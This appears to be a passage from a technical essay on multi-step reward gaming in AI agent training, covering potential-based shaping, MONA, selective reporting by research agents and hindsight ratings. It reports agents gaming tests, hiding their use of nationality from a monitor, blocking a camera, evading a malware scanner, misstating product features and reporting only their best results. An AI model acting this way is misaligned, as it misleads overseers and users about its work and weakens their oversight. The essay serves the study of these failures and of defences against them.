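Taking the minimum doesn't fully remove the penalty for length either. Suppose a rater mistakenly gives a very low score to 1% of good steps. An honest run of five steps has a 5% chance of containing at least one such error, while one of 264 steps has a 93% chance. With human labels, a developer would probably need a second opinion on the lowest-rated step before using it to judge the whole run.

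A step the agent skipped, such as running a test, doesn't lower the minimum, so developers still need a separate reward for completing the task.

### Paying for progress

An older remedy rewards changes in how promising the situation is. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced *potential-based shaping*, which assigns a potential $\Phi(s)$ to every situation $s$ and adds this reward when an agent moves to the next situation, $s'$:

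$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the rewards in any loop add up to zero. If the potential is the share of the task completed, an agent that moves from 20% to 60% gains 0.4. It loses 0.4 if it undoes the work, so repeating the cycle earns nothing. Ng and colleagues contrast this with an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. It received a reward for moving closer but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

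Jia and colleagues found a closely related rule for labels based on sampled continuations, such as those in *Math-Shepherd*. Those labels estimate the chance of success after a step. If an agent has a 90% chance of success and rereads the same file ten times, each reread could earn 0.9, for a total of 9. Subtracting the chance of success before each step reduces this total to zero, because rereading doesn't change the chance of success. Jia and colleagues prove that training on these differences preserves the best behavior in the original task. Training on the chances themselves may not preserve it, and in one of their examples the agent loses at least a third of the maximum possible reward as a result.

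Ng and colleagues' guarantee applies to any potential, including one based on mistaken human ratings. A bad potential may slow learning, but it can't change which behavior is best. For the same reason, a good potential can't correct a bad outcome check. If special-casing a leap day passes the tests with less effort than an honest fix, it remains the best strategy after shaping, even if raters give the resulting code a very low potential. To change which strategy is best, the developer has to change the final reward or use the step ratings in a way that doesn't cancel out.

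Shaping also requires raters to judge how promising the situation is after each step, rather than whether the step was right. This may be hard when much of the work is hidden, and an agent could try to make its progress look greater than it is. Any reward for apparent progress cancels out by the end of an episode only if the potential is set to the same value at the end of every episode.

Practical changes can bring back the incentives that shaping removes. T2SPO rewards reductions in predicted distance, but it also rescales the changes and sometimes ignores them. Zhang and colleagues note that the original guarantee therefore no longer holds. One adjustment applies the arsinh function, which shrinks large changes more than small ones. Before further scaling, ten steps that each reduce the distance by 1 would add 8.8 to the reward, while a single setback of 10 would subtract only 3.0. An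 agent that could repeat this cycle would gain 5.8 each time without getting closer to finishing.

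## Gaming that shows only in the whole run

In aggregate gaming, a rater might approve every step of a run but would reject the run after reading it from start to finish. If every step is approved, the gamed run gets a perfect score whether training adds the approvals, multiplies them or takes the lowest.

### Why a rater might approve every step

The argument that approving single steps misses aggregate gaming has three premises:

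1. The rater sees one step and nothing else from the run.
2. The rater answers only whether that step is acceptable.
3. The rater keeps no account of earlier steps.

If all three hold, the label for step $i$ depends only on the action, so $y_i = f(a_i)$. By definition, aggregate gaming consists of actions for which $f(a_i) = 1$. A run that games in this way therefore gets the same labels as an honest run of equal length, and no training method can distinguish the two from the labels. More careful raters wouldn't help, because they would be right to approve each step.

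The argument is valid, but its premises don't hold for all step-level feedback. They roughly hold when someone approves an agent's commands one at a time. They don't hold for the experts who labeled steps for *AgentProcessBench*, because those experts could see the complete trajectory.

If the rater sees the full run so far, the first premise fails. The label becomes $y_i = f(a_i, h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the record of everything before step $i$. The rater also doesn't need to remember earlier steps, since they can look back at them. But the wording of the question can still lead the rater to miss the gaming. Suppose the agent that deletes five outdated-looking tests has reached the fifth. A rater asked "Is this a reasonable deletion?" may say yes even with the whole history on the screen, but might answer differently if asked "Given what the agent has already deleted, should it delete this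 too?" In Mohammadi's experiment with an AI judge, the instructions made a difference even when the judge could see every step.

A developer can also track earlier steps without showing raters the history. For example, a program could count deleted tests and trigger a review after the second deletion. This takes little effort, but it catches only combinations of steps that someone thought to count.

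Raters who see the history and are asked a good question still have to decide which step to mark. If an agent deletes tests over several steps, one rater might object to the third deletion and another to the fifth. This would lower the measured agreement between them, but both labels would discourage the agent from deleting tests when several are already gone.

### Twenty models and one result

A random seed is a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as a model's starting values and the order of its examples. Researchers often train with several seeds to see how much the results vary. Suppose an agent has to improve how a lab trains an image classifier, and its idea has no effect. It trains 20 models that differ only in their seed, measures each on the same test set and reports the best score.

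If the accuracies follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected accuracy of the best of $n$ models is

$$E[\text{best of } n] = \mu + \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is the probability of a value below $x$. For 20 models the integral is 1.87. With a mean accuracy of 80% and a standard deviation of one percentage point, the agent can expect to report about 81.9%, although nothing improved. Five seeds would give 81.2% and a hundred would give 82.5%.

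The result also looks like an improvement over the lab's old method. If the lab trained one model the old way, the best of the agent's 20 would have a 20 in 21 chance of beating it, because each of the 21 models is equally likely to be the best. An honest report would give the average of the 20, about 80.0% with a standard error of 0.2, and the apparent improvement would disappear.

| Judge | What the judge sees | Likely judgement |
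|---|---|---|
| Rater of single commands | A command that trains a model with seed 14 and, separately, a message giving an accuracy of 81.9% | Approves both |
| Rater with the history | The same message, after 20 training commands that differ only in the seed | Can object to the message |
| Person comparing two runs | This run, and another that trains one model and reports 80.2% | Can notice the selection, but may prefer the higher score |
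| Outcome check | The submitted model's score on the test set | Gives 81.9% |

Training with 20 seeds is good practice, so a rater with the history has no reason to object until the agent reports its result. Even then, the gaming may not show only in the whole run. If the agent's message presents 81.9% as the new method's accuracy, we could say that the gaming is in that message and is context-dependent. If the agent writes no message and leaves its best model for the outcome check, no single step is misleading and the objection is to the combination of steps. In both cases, the rater needs to know about the other 19 models. If the agent trains all 20 in one command that prints only the best score, a competent rater can see the problem in that command.

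The history is useful only if the rater recognizes the pattern. An agent that also changes a setting slightly each time, say from 0.0010 to 0.0011, appears to be tuning its method. Tuning is ordinary work when the agent chooses settings on separate validation data. If it chooses them by test score, the reported result is inflated, as it is with seeds. To catch this, the rater has to notice which file each score came from.

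A person comparing whole runs has all the evidence of gaming, but their task is to say which run is better, and they may see 20 training runs as a sign of thoroughness.

The outcome check correctly shows only that the submitted model scores 81.9% on that test set. Part of the model's lead may be luck with those particular questions, which would disappear on new ones. Part may be real, because some seeds do produce better models, and that could be enough for a developer who only wants one good classifier. But a developer who wants a better training method would have to train the model again with new seeds, and would then get about 80%.

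### The same step rewards with two kinds of training

Step ratings can also fail when an agent learns to use one step to make a later reward easier to get. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by training agents with two methods that used the same reward for each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited each step with its own reward and later ones, while their method, MONA, credited each step only with its own. AI models and fixed programs, not people, supplied all the rewards in these experiments.

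In the coding task, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness. A program scored the code by the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code. The researchers told the agent that it was a "bad programmer" because the model was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it.

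The MONA paper plots all ten training runs for each method, each with a different random seed. By about 500 training steps, agents under ordinary training had learned to write valid but trivial tests, then poor code that passed them. When one problem asked for a list to be sorted, the agent wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list.

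The researchers then scored the code on good tests that the agents had not written. On average, ordinary training led to higher reward during training but worse code, as measured by these held-out tests. Agents under both methods tried the trick during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

This is good evidence that rewarding each step doesn't by itself prevent gaming across steps, but it is weaker evidence about human raters. The model that scored the tests saw all ten together, but its instructions were to judge whether each test was valid and correct and then average the scores, so ten copies of one correct test earned full marks. The researchers had deliberately left whether the tests covered the problem out of the scoring criteria. A person who saw the same test ten times would reject it. The agent needed both steps to benefit from the trick, but a competent rater could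 have caught it at the first step.

An earlier stage of training would have been harder for people to judge. One problem asked for code to capitalize the first and last letter of every word in a text. After 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinary agent tested only single words or empty texts, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. Almost every single-word test was correct, and a rater could easily have accepted them all without noticing that none checked a text with two words. The researchers suspect that the lack of longer texts was the first sign of gaming, before the training curves clearly showed it.

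The length penalty, which subtracted 0.002 from the reward for each character of code, may have made the trick more attractive. On the sorting problem, honest code would also have passed honest tests, so the agent left out only the eight characters of "sorted()" and avoided a penalty of 0.016. But if an honest solution needed 300 more characters than a trivial one, the trick would avoid a penalty of 0.6, more than half the reward for passing every test. With a smaller penalty, ordinary training might have produced less gaming.

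### Loans, a camera and an auction

In the second environment, an agent first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the "right" decision always matched nationality, but matched whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average an agent could earn without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

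Over five seeds, agents under ordinary training scored above 0.4, even though a monitoring model found almost no mention of nationality in their rewritten applications. MONA agents scored about 0.4. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the original applications, the MONA agents' scores stayed about the same but the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, so the ordinary agents had been using nationality.

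A person reading one of these runs from start to finish might have found nothing wrong, because the rewritten application looked plausible and the decision followed from it. The researchers found the problem by changing one fact and rerunning the agents. Some gaming across steps may be hard to see even in a whole run, and comparing two runs would help only if someone had made them differ in the right way.

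The monitor had little influence. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still used nationality without mentioning it. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

The third environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per move. The researchers wanted it to push in only one box, and the camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. But an agent could push a box in front of the camera and then put both boxes in the hole, earning about twice as much. The agent pushed in one box as intended when the optimization horizon was one step, but it blocked the camera more often with longer horizons. In another test, an agent that always blocked the camera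 learned to stop when trained with MONA.

Each move in the grid is harmless on its own, but a rater who knew about the camera would probably object when the box reached it. In all three environments, the agent needed several steps to game the task, but the steps were few and at least one might look suspicious to an informed person. None of the experiments tested a long series of steps that a person would approve one by one.

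Agents don't always learn such strategies through ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction in which two agents bid against each other over several rounds, and expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this, and even found ways to signal how much they could pay, but went back to competing. The researchers suspect the complicated training setup was the cause.

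### Research agents that report their best result

Evidence from research agents is closer to the example of the 20 seeds. In the discussion of *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one experimenter describes having Claude work on a model that processes images. The instructions warned against overfitting to the validation data and said the true goal was performance on a hidden test set. Even so, Claude's last 13 submissions were variations of one algorithm with different random seeds.

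If the 13 submissions differed only in their seeds, the best would be expected to score 1.7 standard deviations above the average. The experimenter had also told Claude to submit 20 times before finishing. An agent that has run out of ideas after seven submissions still has 13 to make, and changing the seed is about the easiest way to make them. A rater might have approved each of these submissions as following the instructions.

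A limit on submissions is a crude way to take an agent's earlier steps into account. Anthropic considered one for a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents doing alignment research, which could send predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked. Unlimited submissions made reward hacking worse, but a limit suppressed the hacking only when it was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same hacks appeared.

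Selection can be just as misleading in statistics. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if it has a p-value of 0.05 or lower. If there is no effect and researchers fix the analysis in advance, they should get a significant result about 5% of the time. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data with no effects and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%.

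To see how much searching this represents, suppose an agent runs $k$ independent analyses and reports the most significant. If there is no real effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^k$. This gives 54% for 15 analyses, 88% for 41 and 98% for 76. Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so these numbers are rough. An agent can also select a result without running many tests, for instance by looking at the data and then choosing the group with the largest difference.

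The user asked for a defensible finding and would presumably reject a p-value that an agent had found by searching through noise. The user also asked for a compelling finding, which invites such a search, so one could argue that the agents did as they were told. There may be no wrong command anywhere in the search, because each analysis could have been valid if the agent had chosen it in advance.

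Gunsilius and colleagues propose a way to measure selection without reading the run. They reset the agent and give it random subsamples of the data, some on which its original analysis looks at least as significant as before and some on which it doesn't. They then check how often the agent chooses the same analysis again:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{how often it chooses the analysis when the result looks favorable}}{\text{how often it chooses the analysis overall}}$$

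An agent that ignores the results when choosing an analysis has a $\lambda$ of 1. An agent that chooses an analysis 60% of the time when the result looks favorable, but only 30% of the time overall, has a $\lambda$ of 2. The corrected p-value is the reported one multiplied by $\lambda$, so the second agent's 0.04 would become 0.08 and no longer be significant. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%.

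The researchers also tried their method on data from two published papers. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favorable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same analysis. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. A rater who read its good intentions in the trajectory could easily have been reassured.

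Replaying an agent shows what it would have done with other data, which neither a step rater nor a person reading one run can see. But it takes many runs, and works only if the agent chooses the same analysis often enough to measure. An agent given a very open request, such as to find something interesting, may rarely choose the same analysis twice.

Research agents don't always select favorable results, even when people expect them to. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies of agents that carried out whole AI research projects. Seven of 11 people had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick results or search for significant ones. Reviewers checked the raw model calls and all the code the agents committed, and found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with claims that would have been easier to promote, then dropped them in favor of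 negative results. Some collaborators thought the agents settled on a negative result too early, which they considered similar to reward hacking. Two projects are too few to estimate how common selective reporting is.

In early trials with few agents and few repetitions, Prasad and colleagues found that agents cheated less when they had strict instructions to follow a scientific process and less freedom in how they worked. They also found that open-ended tasks seldom led to cheating, because an agent could go on making small, legitimate changes indefinitely. Even legitimate changes can add up to gaming, however. If an agent measures every change on the same test data and keeps whichever scores best, a long series of changes can raise the score without improving the work.

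### A good result can impress the judge

Comparing whole runs doesn't solve the problem if the judge relies on the result. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested this in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* on two systems that automate machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each system carries out several versions of a project and uses an AI model to decide which to pursue or report. For each project, the researchers selected five versions that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so the version with the worst training and validation results had the best test result.

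An expert should be suspicious of such a version, because there is no obvious reason for a model that does badly on training and validation data to do well on the test. Choosing a version by its test score also makes the test part of the selection, as in the example of the 20 seeds.

| System | Version chosen | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
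| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |
| Agent Laboratory | Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |

The judge in The AI Scientist v2 looks at all five versions together, including their plans, code and results, and picks one. This is close to comparing trajectories, and the judge chose the most suspicious version about half the time. Agent Laboratory's judge scores each version separately, and the reversed scores misled it less often. Side-by-side comparison may have led the judge to rely more on the test scores, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to tell from this experiment. The experiment also had no human judges, and a person who knew why researchers keep test data separate might have done much better.

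The record of a run does help a judge who is looking for selective reporting. Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor 200 projects, half of which had reported only favorable results after trying several approaches on the test data. With just the final paper, the auditor was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 70% of the time. It caught 67% of the biased projects instead of 32%, and its false alarm rate hardly changed. The auditor did not have to choose the best project, which may partly explain why more information helped it but had not protected the judge in The AI Scientist v2.

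### How much gaming needs several steps

Many known hacks need only one command. In Farquhar and colleagues' coding task, an agent could skip the trivial tests and write code that checks for each test's input and returns the expected answer. They acknowledge that MONA wouldn't prevent this single-step hack. The typical run that Li and colleagues collected in HackBench also has only one hacking command.

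HackBench can't be used to measure how rare aggregate gaming is, because a run that misleads through many individually acceptable choices would be hard to create by inserting commands and hard to label command by command. METR's searches for natural hacks could also miss an agent that reports the best of 20 seeds without saying so, since its run may contain no odd score or telltale word.

A developer therefore has good reason to rate single steps, but less reason to rely on those ratings alone. A rater who has read the whole run to label its steps can also say whether they would accept the result, given everything the agent did to get it. In the example of the 20 models, the rater could then record an objection that applies to no single training command.

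## Approving steps without rewarding later results

A rater's objection to a whole run helps only if the rater recognizes the gaming. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) for cases where nobody recognizes it. The optimization is myopic because it has a one-step horizon. The approval is non-myopic because an overseer rates how useful each step seems likely to be for the rest of the task. A step that prepares for a later payoff therefore earns credit only if the overseer can see why it is useful.

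### The two training targets

At step $i$, ordinary training looks for the action with the highest expected total of current and later rewards. MONA looks for the action with the highest sum of two rewards for the current step:

$$\text{Ordinary: }\;\mathbb{E}\Big[r_i+\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j\Big]\qquad\qquad\text{MONA: }\;r^I_i+r^A_i$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward, such as the share of tests the code passes, and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's foresight rating. Either can be zero.

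Suppose an agent repairing the booking program first writes tests and then edits the code. It can test a single leap day or several kinds of year. A hurried overseer hardly notices the difference and rates the first set of tests 0.50 and the second 0.55. The reward for the code edit is then the share of the agent's tests that the code passes.

| Tests the agent writes | Rating of the tests | Expected reward for the code | Credit for the tests, ordinary training | Credit for the tests, MONA |
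|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leap day | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Several years | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.25 | 0.55 |

Ordinary training favors the narrow tests because they make the next reward easy to get. To prevent this, the overseer would have to rate the better tests more than 0.30 higher, whereas under MONA rating them higher by any amount is enough.

A MONA agent can still plan, though MONA changes which plans training reinforces. An agent trained one step at a time can pursue a long task, just as a language model trained to predict one word at a time can write a coherent paragraph.

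### What the agent still gains by influencing

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove a theorem about incentives. Arrows run from each action to the situation it produces, and from there to later situations and rewards. An agent has a *control incentive* on anything that lies on a path from its action to a reward that counts for that action. Under ordinary training, the agent has a control incentive on every later situation and reward, while under MONA it has one only on the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval.

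When a MONA agent writes tests, it gains nothing from making the code's reward easier to earn. It can still gain by making the tests look better to the overseer than they are, for instance with a persuasive comment. The proof also depends on the diagram being accurate. If the overseer waits to see how the code turns out before rating the tests, the diagram needs another arrow from the later result to the approval, and the agent again has an incentive to make the code's reward easier to earn.

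### Perfect approval and its catch

Training an agent on one step at a time need not make it worse at its task. Suppose the approval for a step equals the reward that an optimal agent would collect afterwards. The immediate reward plus the approval is then $Q^*$, the highest total reward an agent can expect if it takes that step. The researchers prove that an agent that maximizes this sum at every step therefore behaves optimally.

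The MONA paper proves a weaker result for approval based on a fallible expert. If the approval for each step equals the reward the expert would go on to collect, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best next step on the assumption that the expert takes over afterwards. An agent that imitated the expert perfectly would only match the expert's performance.

"Optimal" here means optimal for the reward in the formula, including any loopholes in it. In the camera setting, the best way to earn that reward was to block the camera, so an overseer whose approval was based on the reward-maximizing agent would have approved of blocking it. The researchers instead calculated approval from an agent that behaved as intended. A short horizon therefore doesn't make MONA safe unless the overseer also approves of steps for the right reasons.

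### Ways to build the approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| Source of the approval | How gaming can get in |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the step would help if they had to finish the task themselves | The agent makes a bad step look helpful |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step is, assuming the agent continues | The same, with more strategies open to the agent |
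| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the prediction | The forecaster foresees a high reward from gaming and doesn't mention the gaming |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the reward they get | The agent steers the overseer into completing the gaming |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Anything that works in the simulator |
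| The agent finishes the real task and the overseer uses the real rewards | Anything that works under ordinary training |

Each option on the list is less safe than the one before it, because approval depends less on whether the overseer understands the step and more on what the step achieves. The first option is very restrictive, since the agent gets no credit for a step that the overseer couldn't build on. The researchers expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in their main experiments. The third can fail even if the forecasts are accurate. In the loan setting, traders in a prediction market might notice that a rewritten application hints at the applicant's nationality, expect a high reward and bid up the price. The overseer would then approve the rewriting without learning why the price was high.

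MONA also rules out labels from sampled continuations, such as those in *Math-Shepherd*, because these labels score a step by the results a model reaches when it continues from that step.

The researchers tested approval based on results in the loan setting. The agent rewrote an application, and a frozen model (one no longer being trained) decided whether to grant the loan. The researchers used the reward for that decision as the approval for the rewrite. The agent gamed the reward again, even though training still credited each step only with its own reward. It learned to describe applicants more or less favorably depending on their nationality, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone of these descriptions.

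Freezing the model prevented the agent from coordinating with its own later steps, but the agent only needed a reader whose reactions it could learn. A person could be misled in the same way. If an agent hands over narrow tests for the booking program, an overseer who finishes the program may write code that passes them and sincerely report that they were useful.

A further analysis suggests that gaming under ordinary training began in much the same way. The researchers gave the agent's rewritten applications to a frozen model and measured how much of the agent's reward the frozen model failed to reproduce:

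$$\frac{R_{\text{agent}}-R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{agent}}}$$

Early in ordinary training the share was low, so the agent was mostly exploiting how an untrained reader reacts. The share rose later, as the agent got better at decoding its own hints. The MONA agent's share was about 50%, but this was because it learned to make better decisions from its summaries, which stayed neutral. A high share alone is therefore not evidence of gaming.

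People can't rate every step of a long training run, so developers would probably train a model to predict human approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this in the camera setting. One small model estimated the chance that a step belonged to the intended behavior, and another estimated the chance that it belonged to gaming. The approval score was the first estimate minus the second.

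| Training in the camera setting | Gaming | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released, so they are not an independent replication. The learned-approval agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. It had barely learned to do anything, and an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to game the task. Heath acknowledges this. Heath also ran most settings only once. It is still unknown whether learned approval stays safe over a full training run.

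### How large a step, how long a horizon

MONA places no limit on what an agent does within one step. If a developer counts "fix the booking program" as a single step, the agent can write narrow tests, write code that passes them, and collect the reward for both. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps well below the size at which an agent could do unacceptable harm in one step. Steps can also be too small, since an overseer may not be able to tell whether a single click is useful.

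For a given step size, the developer can choose a horizon between MONA and ordinary training. One version counts the immediate rewards of $h$ steps, starting with the current one, and the approval at the last of them:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+h-1}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^I_j+r^A_{i+h-1}\Big]$$

With $h=1$ this is MONA. Unlike a cutoff, a discount shrinks distant rewards but still counts them. However, with $h$ above 1, rewards beyond the cutoff can have an indirect influence, because they affect how the agent learns to act at later steps, and those actions affect the rewards within the horizon.

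In the camera setting, where longer horizons led to more gaming, the researchers also varied the quality of the approval. A horizon of one was enough with accurate approval, but when they added random errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without gaming. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it gamed less than with very inaccurate approval.

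The intermediate horizon works because blocking the camera takes more steps than pushing in one box. When the researchers changed the setting so that blocking the camera took more boxes, they could lengthen the horizon further before gaming appeared. A developer can find the safe range by experiment on a small grid with a known trick, but nobody knows how many steps the shortest undiscovered trick takes for an agent with access to a company's files.

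A longer horizon doesn't always raise the total reward. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 over three steps, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first step's reward takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that counts the first two compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. Farquhar and colleagues use an example with the same totals to show why they can't prove a general rule about horizons.

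### What MONA doesn't solve

MONA doesn't address gaming within a single step. Recent work on chatbots shows that this can be a serious problem even when each reply earns only its own reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model trained one reply at a time learned to exploit its reward model. Training on whole conversations led to some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once. The reward kept rising while performance on a separate benchmark improved at first and then declined. The paper didn't test MONA's foresight approval, but its single-reply training had the same short horizon.

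Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step gaming is usually easier to detect and prevent. That seems right for code that just looks up each test's answer. The argument is less reassuring for research agents, because even the best model missed many of the hacking commands in HackBench.

An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players, who recognized it as brilliant only after the game. An overseer rating that move before seeing the result would probably have discouraged it. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so learning from results is the better choice there. MONA is more attractive when a good result may come from gaming the reward.

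The researchers also don't prove that a MONA agent won't game a task over several steps. The agent might learn the early steps of a trick because they happen to earn a good immediate reward. It might also plan toward goals that its training never rewarded. Aggregate gaming is still possible too, because MONA reinforces every test deletion that the overseer approves on its merits.

The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought those systems were too weak and their uses too low-stakes to justify the loss of performance. They advised developers instead to improve monitoring and to correct the reward when they found a system gaming it. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer did not trust the monitor to catch them all.

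In one of their examples, an agent told to make money learns to send emails containing ransomware. A scanner detects the malicious code, and the developer penalizes the agent each time. Ordinary training might then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code as a separate step before sending it would bring no reward, because it wouldn't look any more useful to the overseer. An agent that did both in one command could still learn to avoid the penalty.

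### The case for hindsight

A foresight rating depends on what the rater expects to happen, and the agent can influence those expectations. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters should see the consequences before giving a rating. They trained small chatbots to advise customers who were choosing among three products. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them.

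Llama-3.1-70B, an AI model, simulated the customers and gave preferences between pairs of conversations, either right after the conversations or after receiving the purchase outcomes. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and scored how well customers actually did. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

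With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' score fell below zero, which means they would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and the customers' score rose.

The researchers then had 200 people use the finished chatbots in two experiments, each with different participants. Ten people used each chatbot in each of ten shopping scenarios.

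| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customers' score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who collects foresight ratings. People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots at the end of the conversation, so their ratings at that point did not reveal that one was misleading. However, these people only evaluated the chatbots, and the AI model produced all the training labels in the main experiments.

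The hindsight chatbot also did better on tests unrelated to shopping. It averaged 0.50 on a set of hallucination tests, compared with 0.43 for the other chatbot and 0.44 for the model before either kind of training.

But the customers who gave immediate ratings lacked the product data. An overseer with the list of features could have rejected the false claim about 8K resolution without waiting for a purchase. The study therefore shows that seeing the consequences helps uninformed raters, but not that it helps well-informed ones. Developers can't always supply the missing facts, and observing the consequences is sometimes the only way to discover them.

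Liang and colleagues also tried to keep the chatbot from influencing the evidence. They simulated the outcomes, and in their theory the simulator's picture of the world must not depend on what the chatbot wrote. For example, a television's resolution stays the same even if the chatbot persuades someone to buy it.

### Whether foresight is worth the trouble

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training makes supervision much harder without a clear gain in safety. A developer who trains a Go program on results only has to recognize a win, but an overseer who gives foresight ratings has to know which moves are good, and so has to play better than the program. One possible answer is to give the overseer help from other AI systems, so that together they know more than the agent. Whether such help can keep pace with very capable agents is an open question.

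Ngo also pointed out that any approval function has an equivalent reward for ordinary training. If $M(s,a)$ is the approval for action $a$ in situation $s$, the equivalent reward is

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. This reward subtracts in advance whatever the agent can gain at the next step, much as potential-based shaping does. In the example of the booking program, with $\gamma=1$, the narrow tests would earn 0.50 − 1.00 = −0.50 and the code 1.00, for a total of 0.50. The broader tests would earn 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15 and the code 0.70, for a total of 0.55. Ordinary training on this reward would therefore prefer the broader tests, exactly as MONA does.

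The equivalence shows that a short horizon does not by itself prevent long-term planning. The choice of method still matters, because a developer needs the approvals to calculate the equivalent reward. Developers who train on results usually use a simpler reward, such as the share of tests passed, and an error in that reward can reinforce a long chain of preparatory steps. An error in one foresight rating directly reinforces only the step that received it, although a rater who repeats the error can still reinforce a whole chain.

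Ngo's argument about manipulation is harder to answer. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and intends to include propaganda later. To judge whether the first paragraph belongs in a good book, the overseer has to predict what follows. If the prediction is detailed enough, it will include the propaganda, which may sway the overseer. An overseer who predicts the rest only vaguely would avoid this but couldn't reward good plans that depend on details.

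A compromise is to wait until the run ends and then rate each step separately, as the experts did for *AgentProcessBench*. The rater no longer has to predict where a step will lead, and each label can still apply to its own step alone. But if several steps produce an ending that misleads the rater, the rater may approve of all of them. Training on those labels would then reinforce those steps, as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

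### Which gaming each side has in view

Rating in hindsight is meant to prevent flattery. Farquhar and colleagues classify this flattery as single-step gaming and prefer to address it by giving overseers better tools. They are mainly concerned about agents that arrange the evidence over several steps. Step-level approval and hindsight ratings fail in different cases.

| Case | Foresight rating with a one-step horizon | Rating after seeing the consequences |
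|---|---|---|
| A chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution | Can reward the claim if the rater lacks the product data | Can penalize it once the customer has the television |
| An agent writes narrow tests, then code that passes them | Gives the tests no credit for making the code's reward easier | Can reward the tests because everything passed |
| An agent deletes five tests, each for a fair reason | Can approve every deletion | Can catch the problem if a later failure exposes it |

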